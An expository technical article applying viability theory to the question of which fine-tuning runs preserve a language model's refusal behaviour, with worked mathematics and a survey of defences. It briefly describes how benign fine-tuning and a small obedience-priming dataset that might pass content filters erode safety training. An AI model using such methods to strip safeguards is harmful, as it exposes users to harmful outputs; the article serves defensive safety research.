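# Viability theory and the preservation of a model's safety under further fine-tuning

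## Fine-tuning, safety behaviour and training trajectories

Viability theory is the mathematics of systems that must stay within constraints as they change over time. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which a system can stay within its constraints. A language model in training is such a system if someone requires it to stay safe. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and publishes it. Other people then train it further for their own purposes, and others build on the result. The question is which of these later training runs preserve the model's safety properties.

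Open models are commonly modified more than once. Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing them, indexed 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how they derive from one another, and one IBM language model there had 146 derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads are of models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Someone at the end of such a chain may know little about the safety training the first developer did.

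### Parameters, alignment and refusal

A language model assigns a probability, written π_θ(y|x), to each possible answer y given a prompt x. Its parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and together they form a vector θ. A model with eight billion parameters is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and training moves that point.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in very large collections of text, then give it alignment training. The two common methods of alignment training are supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of the desired answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers of the kind people prefer (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*). The safety part of this training teaches the model to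 refuse unsafe requests. For example, when asked how to rob a bank, the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "I can't fulfill that request" (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*).

Refusal is only one safety property. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a collection of skills, including medical and factual accuracy, that can degrade independently. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning still concerns refusal, which is the easiest safety property to count.

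### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues training from the aligned model, whose parameters will be θ* from here on, using a smaller and more specialised dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as the choice of a displacement Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ* + Δθ),

where sᵢ is a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), uᵢ a user's message and aᵢ the answer that the trainer wants. The sum runs over the trainer's own examples. Behaviour on harmful requests enters it only if the dataset happens to contain some.

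Full fine-tuning can change every coordinate of θ. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA (up to a fixed scaling factor). If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than either d or k. Training updates only A and B. With r = 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

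B starts at zero, so a LoRA run begins exactly at θ*, as full fine-tuning does. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA then confines the trajectory to points whose difference from θ* has rank at most r in every adapted matrix and is zero everywhere else. This limit applies only within a single run. If one trainer merges BA into the weights and another starts a new LoRA run, the combined change can have rank 2r, and a long enough chain of small adaptations can reach points that no single run could.

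Benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content by someone with no harmful intent. Examples include a school training a model on arithmetic problems and a company training one on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that were not explicitly toxic but were designed to make obedience the model's first priority. The set might pass a content filter, but training on it is an attack because the intent is harmful. Intent has no direct effect on the training trajectory, since only the data enter the loss. Harmless data can also weaken refusal.

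### Two measures of safety behaviour

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Researchers give the model a fixed list of these requests and have a judge, usually a second language model, sort the answers. Cao and colleagues call their version harmful compliance. Their judges sort the answers into four groups: refusals, deflections (lecturing the user or offering something harmless instead), compliance, and nonsense. Only compliance counts towards the rate, so a model that training had reduced to gibberish would appear perfectly safe.

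The other common measure is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge and give it the policy on prohibited uses, the request, the answer and a rating rubric. They report the average score over 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven prohibited categories, and a harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that score 5.

Two models can have the same average harmfulness score but different harmfulness rates. If 20 of 100 answers score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.8 and the harmfulness rate is 20%. If 80 answers score 2 and 20 score 1, the average is also 1.8, but the rate is zero. Anyone who defines a "safe" model by a threshold has to specify whether the threshold applies to the average or the rate, and also which requests, judge and rule for generating answers to use.

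A second, mathematical difficulty is that the measured attack success rate changes in jumps while the parameters vary continuously, so the rate has no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues, for example, evaluate on 288 requests, so the smallest possible change in their rate is about a third of a percentage point.

### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Let L(θ) be the loss on the fine-tuning data and g(θ) its gradient, the vector of slopes of L with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeats a single step:

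θ(k+1) = θ(k) − ηg(θ(k)).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Since the current point determines the next one, training is a discrete-time dynamical system, and the sequence θ(0), θ(1), θ(2), … is the training trajectory. The trajectory can be short, as in the LoRA recipe of Cao and colleagues, which has 200 steps of eight examples each.

If η shrinks towards zero while t = kη measures elapsed time, the sequence turns into a curve that obeys

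dθ/dt = −g(θ(t)).

This is gradient flow. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) treat gradient descent as Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for a differential equation, applied to gradient flow. If g is locally Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded near every point, then exactly one solution starts from each point, and it continues forever unless it runs off to infinity. Two different solution curves therefore never cross. The loss never increases along a solution, because dL/dt = −‖g‖².

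Most theory about training trajectories uses the flow, but real training uses the steps, so the gap between them matters. Elkabetz and Cohen prove how small η must be for the steps to stay within a chosen distance of the flow up to time T. For a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a single η works for all T. If the loss is convex but may be flat in places, the bound on η shrinks like 1/T. For non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have, the bound shrinks exponentially in T in the worst case. They argue that certain types of network do much better than this, but their argument assumes that the weights start near zero, and fine-tuning starts from a trained model.

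*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes where gradient flow stops being a good approximation to gradient descent. Take a loss in one variable, L = ½Sx², with curvature S. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η = 0.1, x changes sign at each step for both S = 15 and S = 25, but it shrinks in the first case, where the factor is −0.5, and grows in the second, where it is −1.5. The threshold is S = 2/η, here 20. In a network, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, takes the place of S, and it tends to climb during training until it reaches 2/η. Gradient descent then oscillates instead of diverging, because the oscillation pushes the sharpness back down. Gradient flow follows gradient descent closely below the threshold, but at the threshold the averaged path of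 gradient descent follows a different equation, called the central flow. The derivation covers training on the full dataset at every step, which is rarely done with language models.

### Noise and momentum

Practical training estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, a mini-batch. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, write this estimate as the full gradient plus a noise term with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. In continuous time the result is a stochastic differential equation,

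dθ = −g(θ)dt + √η Σ^½ dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. A single starting point no longer has a single future. The same model, data and learning rate give a different trajectory for every random order of the examples, and a statement about safety has to cover either all of those trajectories or a stated proportion of them.

Modelling the gradient noise as Brownian is also an approximation. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) models the usual practice in training code of shuffling the dataset and using each example once. At any fixed θ, the mini-batches' gradient errors then sum to exactly zero over a full pass. Brownian noise has no such constraint and can in principle keep pushing in the same direction indefinitely.

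Momentum makes each update depend on past gradients as well as the present one. In its basic form, the step is −η times the sum of all gradients so far, with a gradient from j steps ago weighted by βʲ. At β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has about 35% of the weight of the current one. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, separately for each parameter. With either method, θ alone no longer determines what happens next. To describe training as a dynamical system, one must add the running sum or averages to the state, which for Adam triples its dimension.

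Cattaneo and Shigida also give a way to avoid the enlargement. They replace the optimiser with an update that depends on θ alone plus a correction of order η², and the two trajectories stay within a distance of order η² for a number of steps of order 1/η. For plain momentum, averaged over the order of the examples, the replacement acts like gradient descent with step size η/(1−β) on a modified loss:

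L + η β/(2(1−β)²) ‖g‖² + η β/(2(1−β)(1+β)) tr(Σ)/b,

where b is the batch size and tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, is the total variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Both added terms favour flatter regions of parameter space. Momentum therefore changes where a trajectory goes as well as how fast it gets there, and a safety analysis of gradient flow on L alone would miss the difference.

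### KL divergence and the Fisher information matrix

A distance in parameter space says little about behaviour. Some directions change a model's answers a great deal, and others hardly at all. The usual measure of behavioural change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's answers and the new one's:

KL = Σ_y π_θ*(y|x) log[π_θ*(y|x) / π_θ(y|x)],

averaged over the prompts x of interest. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Unlike the attack success rate it varies smoothly with θ.

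For small changes it has a simple form. At θ = θ* the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope there vanishes too, and the leading term is quadratic. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives the matrix of that quadratic term step by step. It is the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇log π_θ*(y|x) ∇log π_θ*(y|x)ᵀ],

with the answers y drawn from the model itself, and so

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

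KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that swapping the two models does not change this leading term. The error is third order in Δθ.

Consider a toy model with two parameters and one harmful prompt, which it either refuses or answers. Let the log-odds of refusal be 10θ₁ + θ₂ plus a constant, and let the probability of refusal start at 0.9. The definition then gives F = 0.9 × 0.1 × vvᵀ with v = (10, 1), or

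F = [9, 0.9; 0.9, 0.09],

with a semicolon between the rows. Lower θ₁ by 0.02. The formula gives ½ × 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0018, the exact divergence is 0.0019, and refusal falls from 90% to about 88%. The same change in θ₂ gives 0.000018, a hundred times less. If θ₁ rises by 0.002 while θ₂ falls by 0.02, the log-odds stay where they were and nothing happens at all. A larger step exposes the limits of the formula: lowering θ₁ by 0.1 gives 0.045 by the formula and 0.059 exactly, with refusal down to 77%.

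F is too large to write out for a real model. With eight billion parameters, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations or compute products of F with single vectors. The choice of prompts also matters. Springer and colleagues average over the prompts that define a safety skill rather than over the fine-tuning data, because a direction that barely affects answers to arithmetic problems may strongly affect refusals.

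The KL divergence measures change rather than harm. A model that switched from one polite refusal phrase to another would show a large divergence but an unchanged attack success rate. To treat change as harm, Springer and colleagues rely on the idealised assumption, as they call it, that the aligned model already answers exactly as its developers intend, so every departure counts as a loss.

Fine-tuning starts from a known model and changes it through updates that the trainer partly controls and that are partly random. Safety is a constraint on where those updates may take the model. Viability theory suits this problem because it concerns which starting points and choices keep a trajectory inside a region, and this can be determined without predicting the exact path of any single run.

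## Invariant sets, viable states and viability kernels

A viability problem has two parts: a rule that gives the velocities a system can have in each state, and a set K of states that the system must not leave. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, write the two parts as

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0.

They date the theory to 1976 and present this line as a translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*, with F as the chance and K as the necessity. Nagumo had already proved the basic theorem for ordinary differential equations in 1942. According to Aubin's *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999), mathematicians apparently forgot it and then rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years. Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) set out the theorems for systems whose state does not determine their velocity.

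A set of states K is viable if, from every state in K, at least one possible trajectory stays in K forever. It is invariant if every possible trajectory does. Viability is enough when a competent controller chooses the trajectory, because the controller needs only one that is safe. If nobody controls the system, or the controller is careless or hostile, K has to be invariant.

### The braking car

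A car is at distance D from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. The driver chooses the acceleration u, anywhere from −a (full braking) to a, so

D′ = −v and v′ = u.

Let K be the set of states with D ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, meaning that the car has not hit the wall and is not reversing. Full braking stops the car within a distance of v²/2a, so the driver can avoid the wall exactly when

v² ≤ 2aD.

This set of states is the viability kernel of K. With a = 5 m/s² and D = 10 m, the kernel includes speeds up to v = 10 m/s. At any higher speed, the car is still in K at that moment but can't avoid hitting the wall. At 12 m/s, for example, it needs 14.4 metres to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall after 1.07 seconds, at 6.6 m/s.

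The kernel is viable but not invariant. A driver who accelerates will hit the wall from any starting point in it.

### Differential inclusions

A differential inclusion x′ ∈ F(x) assigns a set of velocities to each state, whereas a differential equation x′ = f(x) assigns only one. A solution of the inclusion is any curve x(t) whose velocity belongs to F(x(t)) at almost every time t. For a system with a control u, F(x) is the set of all f(x, u) with u in the set of permitted controls U(x). For the car, F(D, v) = {−v} × [−a, a].

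A set of velocities can also represent uncertainty. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, study the inclusion

x′ ∈ −∇V(x) + λB,

where B is the unit ball, as a counterpart to noisy gradient descent on a landscape V. The velocity may differ from the negative gradient by any vector of length up to λ, and nobody assigns probabilities to the differences. Brownian noise, by contrast, has probabilities but no bound. A result about all solutions of the inclusion therefore covers the worst case within the bound, and is worth as much as the bound is.

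### The tangent cone and Nagumo's theorem

To find out whether a trajectory can stay in K, one does not have to solve the equation. It is enough to compare the velocities with the shape of K. The tangent cone T_K(x) at a point x of K is the set of directions q for which

lim inf (ε → 0⁺) dist(x + εq, K)/ε = 0.

In other words, there are arbitrarily short steps in direction q that end in K or miss it by a distance negligible compared with the step. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced this cone independently in the early 1930s. At an interior point of K the cone contains every direction, and at a corner of a square it is a quadrant. If K is the set where a smooth safety margin h satisfies h(x) ≥ 0, then at a boundary point with ∇h(x) ≠ 0 the cone is the half-space of directions with ∇h(x)·q ≥ 0, along which h does not decrease to first order. Mathematicians have proposed other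 tangent cones, and *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that they coincide on convex sets but can differ on nonconvex sets.

**Nagumo's theorem.** Let K be closed and f continuous on K. From every state in K, at least one solution of x′ = f(x) stays in K for some positive time if and only if

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

If f also grows at most linearly, meaning ‖f(x)‖ ≤ c(1 + ‖x‖) for some constant c, the solution can stay in K forever.

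One direction is simple. If a trajectory stays in K, a short step along its velocity ends very near K, so the velocity is in the tangent cone. For the other direction, Aubin modifies Euler's method so that each step goes from x to x + εf(x) and then to the nearest point of K. Because f(x) is tangent to K, the correction is small compared with ε. As ε shrinks, a subsequence of these corrected paths converges to a curve that solves the equation and lies in K.

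The proof uses the closedness of K to find nearest points and to keep the limit inside K, and the continuity of f to show that the limit is a solution. The growth condition prevents a solution from going to infinity in finite time. For example, x′ = x² violates the growth condition but satisfies the tangency condition on K = [0, ∞), and its solution from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which exists only until t = 1.

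Nagumo's theorem gives viability, which can be weaker than invariance even for a differential equation. Let f(x) = 2√x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and let K be the set x ≤ 0. The tangency condition holds at every point of K. From x = 0, one solution stays at 0, but x(t) = t² is also a solution and leaves K immediately. A Lipschitz condition on f makes solutions unique, as it does for gradient flow, and viability and invariance then coincide. Aubin stresses that viability depends only on the values of f on K, while invariance also depends on its values outside K, as this example illustrates.

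A velocity that runs along the boundary of K satisfies Nagumo's condition, but a tiny error can push the state out of K. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) therefore uses a smaller cone of directions that still lead into K after any sufficiently small change. With this cone, the theorem characterises a stricter kind of invariance that persists under small perturbations of f.

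The condition is difficult to check because it must hold at infinitely many boundary points. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for polyhedra, ellipsoids and cones, and proposes optimisation methods for verifying them.

### The viability and invariance theorems

With a set of velocities at each state, Nagumo's condition splits in two.

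**Viability theorem.** Let K be closed, and let F have non-empty convex values, a closed graph and at most linear growth. Then K is viable if and only if

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K.

**Invariance theorem.** Let K be closed, and let F be locally Lipschitz with non-empty compact values. Then K is invariant if and only if

F(x) ⊂ T_K(x) for every x in K.

So viability requires one permitted velocity that does not point out of K, and invariance requires that none of them does.

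A closed graph means that if states xₙ converge to x, and velocities qₙ in F(xₙ) converge to q, then q is in F(x). Together with the convexity of each F(x), this ensures that a limit of approximate solutions is a solution. Suppose K = [−1, 1], and the velocity is +1 when x is negative, −1 when x is positive, and either −1 or +1 at zero. The graph is closed, and F meets the tangent cone everywhere. But F(0) is not convex, and no solution starts from 0, because a move in either direction would meet a velocity pointing back, and staying still requires velocity zero, which is not in F(0). If −1 is the only velocity at zero, the values are convex but the graph is not closed, and there is still no solution from 0. If F(0) is the whole interval [−1, 1], the state can stay at zero and K is viable.

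The invariance theorem requires the Lipschitz condition. It does not require convexity, since it concerns solutions that already exist. *Monotone Control Systems* uses a version for maps that are locally Lipschitz, compact-valued and locally bounded. Suppose a trajectory has strayed a small distance δ from K. By the Lipschitz condition, its velocity differs by at most λδ from some permitted velocity at the nearest point of K. That velocity does not point away from K, so δ grows at a rate of at most λδ. If δ starts at zero, this bound keeps it at zero. In the square-root example, the corresponding rate is 2√δ, which allows δ to grow from zero as t².

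For the car, the margin h = 2aD − v² changes at the rate −2v(a + u). On the curve h = 0, with v positive, full braking makes this rate zero and any weaker braking makes it negative. Exactly one velocity in F therefore lies in the tangent cone of the set h ≥ 0, which is enough for viability but not for invariance.

### The viability kernel

Even if K is not viable, it may contain a viable subset. The viability kernel, Viab(K), is the set of states in K from which at least one possible trajectory stays in K forever. Under the conditions of the viability theorem, it is the largest closed viable subset of K.

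Every viable subset of K lies in the kernel by definition. The kernel is itself viable because, if a trajectory stays in K forever, the rest of it from any later moment does too, so every state it passes through is in the kernel. The kernel is closed because, under the same conditions, a limit of trajectories that stay in K is also a trajectory that stays in K.

The kernel is thus the largest closed set S inside K such that F(x) meets T_S(x) at every x in S. This condition uses the tangent cone to S, the set we are trying to find. Checking velocities on the boundary of K can show that K is not viable, but not how far inside K the kernel's boundary lies.

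Every trajectory that starts outside the viability kernel leaves K in finite time. The viability kernel may be all of K, or it may be empty, in which case Aubin calls K a repeller. The invariance kernel is the set of states from which all possible trajectories stay in K. For the car, the invariance kernel is empty because the driver can always accelerate into the wall.

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) computes the kernel for a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. The state consists of the phosphorus input and the concentration in the water. Farming requires a minimum input, a healthy lake requires a maximum concentration, and the farmers and local authorities can change the input only at a limited rate. The lake also recycles phosphorus, faster at higher concentrations. In some states the water is still clean,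 but even reducing the input as fast as permitted will not keep the concentration below its limit. Part of the kernel's boundary is the trajectory that the lake follows under this fastest reduction, just as the curve v² = 2aD is the car's trajectory under full braking.

### The regulation map

The kernel determines which states are acceptable. The regulation map determines which controls are:

R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : f(x, u) ∈ T_Viab(K)(x)}.

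In the interior of the kernel, every control qualifies, at least for a moment, but on the boundary there may be only one that does. In the car example, the driver can do anything while the car is moving and v² < 2aD, but must brake fully once v² = 2aD. At a standstill away from the wall, the only restriction is not to reverse. Alvarez and colleagues point out that once the controls outside R(x) are removed, the kernel is an invariant set of the remaining system, so every trajectory still possible from inside it stays inside.

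A driver who waits until the boundary of the safe region to correct course has no room for error. Control barrier functions, a tool for designing safe controllers, limit how fast a system may approach that boundary.

In discrete time, a control is viable if the next state lies in the kernel. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a controller may need to know far less than the full set of viable controls. In each state, the controller should choose the viable control nearest to the nominal policy, which is the policy an operator would follow if safety were no concern. A learned constraint leads to this choice in every viable state if it permits that control and forbids the unsafe ones that are at least as near to the nominal policy. Its mistakes about other controls don't affect the choice. In a simulation with one state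 variable and one control, the learned constraint omitted 43% of the viable state–control pairs, yet the resulting policy differed from the ideal one by only 2% of the control range on average. The simulated system failed four times during learning.

### Disturbances and the guaranteed kernel

The definition of the viability kernel assumes that the controller can choose any velocity in F(x). Often the velocity also depends on a disturbance that no one controls. The system is then x′ = f(x, u, w), where the controller chooses u and the disturbance w can take any value in a set W. The guaranteed kernel is the set of states from which some control policy keeps the system in K however w varies within W.

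Suppose the road is wet and the car achieves between 60% and 100% of the deceleration the driver asks for. In the worst case, full braking gives 3 m/s², so the guaranteed kernel is v² ≤ 6D. At ten metres, the limit falls from 10 m/s to 7.7 m/s. At 9 m/s the car might stop in time, but no policy can guarantee it.

If there are no disturbances, the guaranteed kernel is the viability kernel. If there are no controls, it is the invariance kernel. When there are both, the set of safe states can depend on whether the controller sees the disturbance before acting. For example, let x′ = u + w, where the control u and the disturbance w both lie between −1 and 1, and let K contain only the point 0. A controller that sees w first can choose u = −w and stay at 0 forever, but one that has to choose u first cannot guarantee this. The discriminating kernel is the set of states that are safe when the controller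 can respond to the current disturbance, and it can be larger than the guaranteed kernel. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses it to account for the error from dividing the state space into cells, treating that error as the disturbance. As the error bound shrinks to zero, the discriminating kernel becomes the viability kernel.

Disturbances can also represent disagreement about the dynamics. In the study by Alvarez and colleagues, the parties use the same measurements and the same K but different models of the lake. Alvarez and colleagues treat each model as a perturbation of a central one, and look for states from which the parties can keep the lake in K whichever model is right. The guarantee covers only those models, so if the lake behaves like none of them, it may still be bound to leave K even from a state in the guaranteed kernel.

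### Capture basins and exit times

Sometimes the aim is to reach a target rather than to stay in K forever. The capture basin of a target C is the set of states from which at least one trajectory reaches C in finite time. The viable-capture basin, Capt(K, C), also requires that trajectory to stay in K until it reaches C, after which it may leave. The absorption basin is the set of states from which every trajectory reaches C in this way.

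Let the target be a standstill, v = 0, at any position. If we ignore the wall, the car travelling at 12 m/s is in the capture basin, because it can stop in 14.4 metres. It is not in the viable-capture basin, because the wall is ten metres away. For this target, the viable-capture basin happens to equal the viability kernel.

The exit time of a trajectory is the first moment at which it leaves K:

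τ_K = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ∉ K}.

Trajectories that start from the same state can have different exit times. The car moving at 12 m/s, ten metres from the wall, hits it after 0.83 seconds if the driver does nothing and after 1.07 seconds under full braking. The upper exit function gives the largest exit time over all trajectories from a state. Under the conditions of the viability theorem, the kernel is the set of states where this function is infinite.

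A finite horizon gives a larger set, the T-viability kernel, which contains the states from which some trajectory stays in K at least until time T. The car at 12 m/s is in the one-second kernel but not in the two-second kernel. The T-viability kernel may be enough for a process that stops at a known time. But if another process then starts from the final state, membership in the kernel does not guarantee that the new process can stay in K.

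### Combining constraints

Safety requirements usually come in several parts, so K is an intersection such as K₁ ∩ K₂. It would be convenient to compute a kernel for each requirement separately and then take the states that belong to both. This can give the wrong answer. A trajectory that stays in K₁ ∩ K₂ stays in both sets, and so

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊂ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂),

but the left-hand side can be strictly smaller.

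For example, let K₁ be the car's original constraint, that it must not hit the wall or reverse, and let K₂ require a speed of at least 2 m/s. The kernel of K₁ is v² ≤ 2aD. K₂ is its own kernel, because the driver can hold the speed constant and K₂ does not involve the wall. Ten metres from the wall, every speed from 2 to 10 m/s is in both kernels. But the kernel of K₁ ∩ K₂ is empty, because a car that never goes slower than 2 m/s will hit the wall within five seconds from that distance, and a car that avoids the wall must eventually violate K₂.

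The invariance kernel of an intersection equals the intersection of the invariance kernels, because if all trajectories from a state stay in K₁ and all of them stay in K₂, then all of them stay in both. This can fail for viability kernels, which require only that at least one trajectory stay in the set. A state may have one trajectory that stays in K₁ and another that stays in K₂, but none that stays in both.

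Alvarez and colleagues give a further reason why separate solutions are hard to combine. Even if all parties agree on K, each may have used a different model of the dynamics to find its solution.

### Lyapunov stability and optimal control

An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if trajectories stay as close to it as one likes, provided they start close enough. Neither stability nor viability implies the other. For x′ = x on K = [−1, 1], the viability kernel is the single point 0. A system that starts there stays forever, but the equilibrium is unstable and every other trajectory leaves K. For x′ = 2 − x on the same K, the equilibrium at 2 is stable and attracts every trajectory, so all trajectories that start in K leave it and the kernel is empty. A viable trajectory also need not settle down. Alvarez and colleagues plot one that alternates forever between raising and lowering the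 phosphorus input.

The two subjects share a technique. A Lyapunov function is a function V that never increases along any trajectory, so every set {x : V(x) ≤ c} is invariant. This condition applies everywhere, whereas the invariance theorem restricts velocities only at the boundary of the set. Lyapunov functions therefore yield invariant sets, but may well not yield the largest one.

Optimal control ranks trajectories by a total cost or reward and selects the best. Viability theory accepts every trajectory that stays in K, and Aubin and colleagues emphasise that choosing among them need not involve forecasting the future. However, the kernel itself depends on the future, so it must be computed beforehand.

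Engineers often try to obtain safety from optimal control by subtracting a penalty for failure from the reward. This can fail because later penalties are discounted. If the discount is e^(−t/τ) with τ = 10 seconds, a failure 30 seconds away carries only 5% of its nominal penalty, and a large enough immediate reward can outweigh it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under mild assumptions on the dynamics, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and is also optimal for the original task with safety as a constraint.

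The result applies to exact optima and does not account for approximation errors. Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice a very large penalty can hinder exploration or make the numerical problem badly conditioned. The smallest sufficient penalty is also usually impossible to compute.

### The kernel in discrete time

Suppose time advances in steps, with x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). No tangent cone is necessary, because one can check directly where the next state lands. For any set S of states, define

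𝒱(S) = {x ∈ S : f(x, u) ∈ S for some u ∈ U(x)}.

This operator removes every state in S from which no control keeps the system in S for one more step. Applying it repeatedly, starting with K₀ = K, gives K₁ = 𝒱(K₀), K₂ = 𝒱(K₁) and so on. Kₙ contains the states from which the system can stay in K for n steps. If there are finitely many states, the process must reach a set from which 𝒱 removes nothing, and that set is the viability kernel.

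A set with 𝒱(S) = S is a fixed point of the operator. The kernel is the greatest fixed point inside K, while the empty set is always the smallest. To see that the kernel is the greatest, let S be any fixed point inside K. If S lies in Kₙ, then every control that keeps the system in S also keeps it in Kₙ, so S = 𝒱(S) lies in 𝒱(Kₙ) = Kₙ₊₁. By induction, S lies in every Kₙ.

In a discrete version of the car example, the distance to the wall is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 4, so K has 55 states. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most one, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. From speed 4 and distance 5, the hardest possible braking moves the car forward by 3 and then 2, which leaves it at the wall with speed 2, and the next step takes it through the wall.

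| Round | States removed | Minimum distance at speed 2 | At speed 3 | At speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The kernel has 45 states. The other ten are in K but doomed.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) adapts the operator to random systems. Each round keeps a state only if some action ensures that every successor with non-zero probability is in the current set. The greatest fixed point is a guaranteed kernel, and on a finite state space the iteration stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. With infinitely many states the iteration may never stop, but the sets Kₙ still shrink to the viability kernel if K and the set of controls are compact and f is continuous.

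A continuous-time trajectory can leave K only by crossing its boundary, so conditions at the boundary are enough to keep it inside, but a discrete-time trajectory can jump out from the interior. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, compares the differential equation x′ = rx(1 − x) with the map x(k+1) = rx(k)(1 − x(k)). The interval [0, 1] is invariant under the differential equation for every r ≥ 0, because the velocity is zero at both ends. Under the map with r = 5, every point between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes above 1 in one step; the midpoint 0.5, for example, goes to 1.25. Points that land in this gap leave one step later, and so on. For any r above 4, the viability kernel of [0, 1] under the map is a Cantor set, which contains infinitely many points but no interval. The map is not a fine approximation of the differential equation. Approximations whose steps shrink to zero recover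 the continuous-time kernel under suitable conditions, but a fixed step size does not guarantee this.

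## Fine-tuning written as a viability problem

To treat fine-tuning as a viability problem, one has to decide what counts as the state, the constraint set, the dynamics, the controls and the disturbances. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, give a general form for systems that move in steps:

x(k+1) = f(k, x(k), u(k), w(k)).

The controller chooses u(k), chance or other people determine w(k), and the state x(k) must satisfy constraints that may change with k. Each of these has a counterpart in fine-tuning.

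| Part of a viability problem | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| State x | The parameters θ and the optimiser's memory m |
| Constraint set K | The parameter settings where the safety margin h(θ) is zero or positive |
| Dynamics f | One step of the optimiser |
| Controls u | The mix of training data, the learning rate, any projection of the update, and the decision to stop |
| Disturbances w | Data that other people choose, and the random sampling of mini-batches |

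### State, controls and disturbances

With momentum or Adam, the state includes both θ and the optimiser's running averages, m. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes training as the evolution of a parameter–optimiser system with memory. The constraint applies only to θ, because m does not affect the model's answers.

One can also count time in whole fine-tuning runs instead of optimiser steps. Someone who downloads only a model's weights starts with empty optimiser averages, so between runs the state is θ alone. The choice of time step matters because the state has to be in K at every time step. If nobody uses the model until the run is over, the model can be unsafe halfway through without doing harm, and one time step should be a whole run. If people use checkpoints (copies saved during training), each of those has to be in K too.

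For plain gradient descent, one step with all the controls in it is

θ(k+1) = Π[θ(k) − η(k)ĝ(θ(k))],

where ĝ is the gradient on a mini-batch from the chosen data mix. Π is an optional projection, which moves the result to the nearest point of some permitted set. Setting η to zero from some step onwards amounts to stopping.

Existing defences use most of these controls. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) compares several methods, including Lisa, which alternates between task data and safety data; SaLoRA, which removes a precomputed safety direction from each gradient; and SafeLoRA, which projects the finished update onto a subspace associated with safety. Vaccine and Booster act earlier, during alignment training, so in viability terms they set the starting state.

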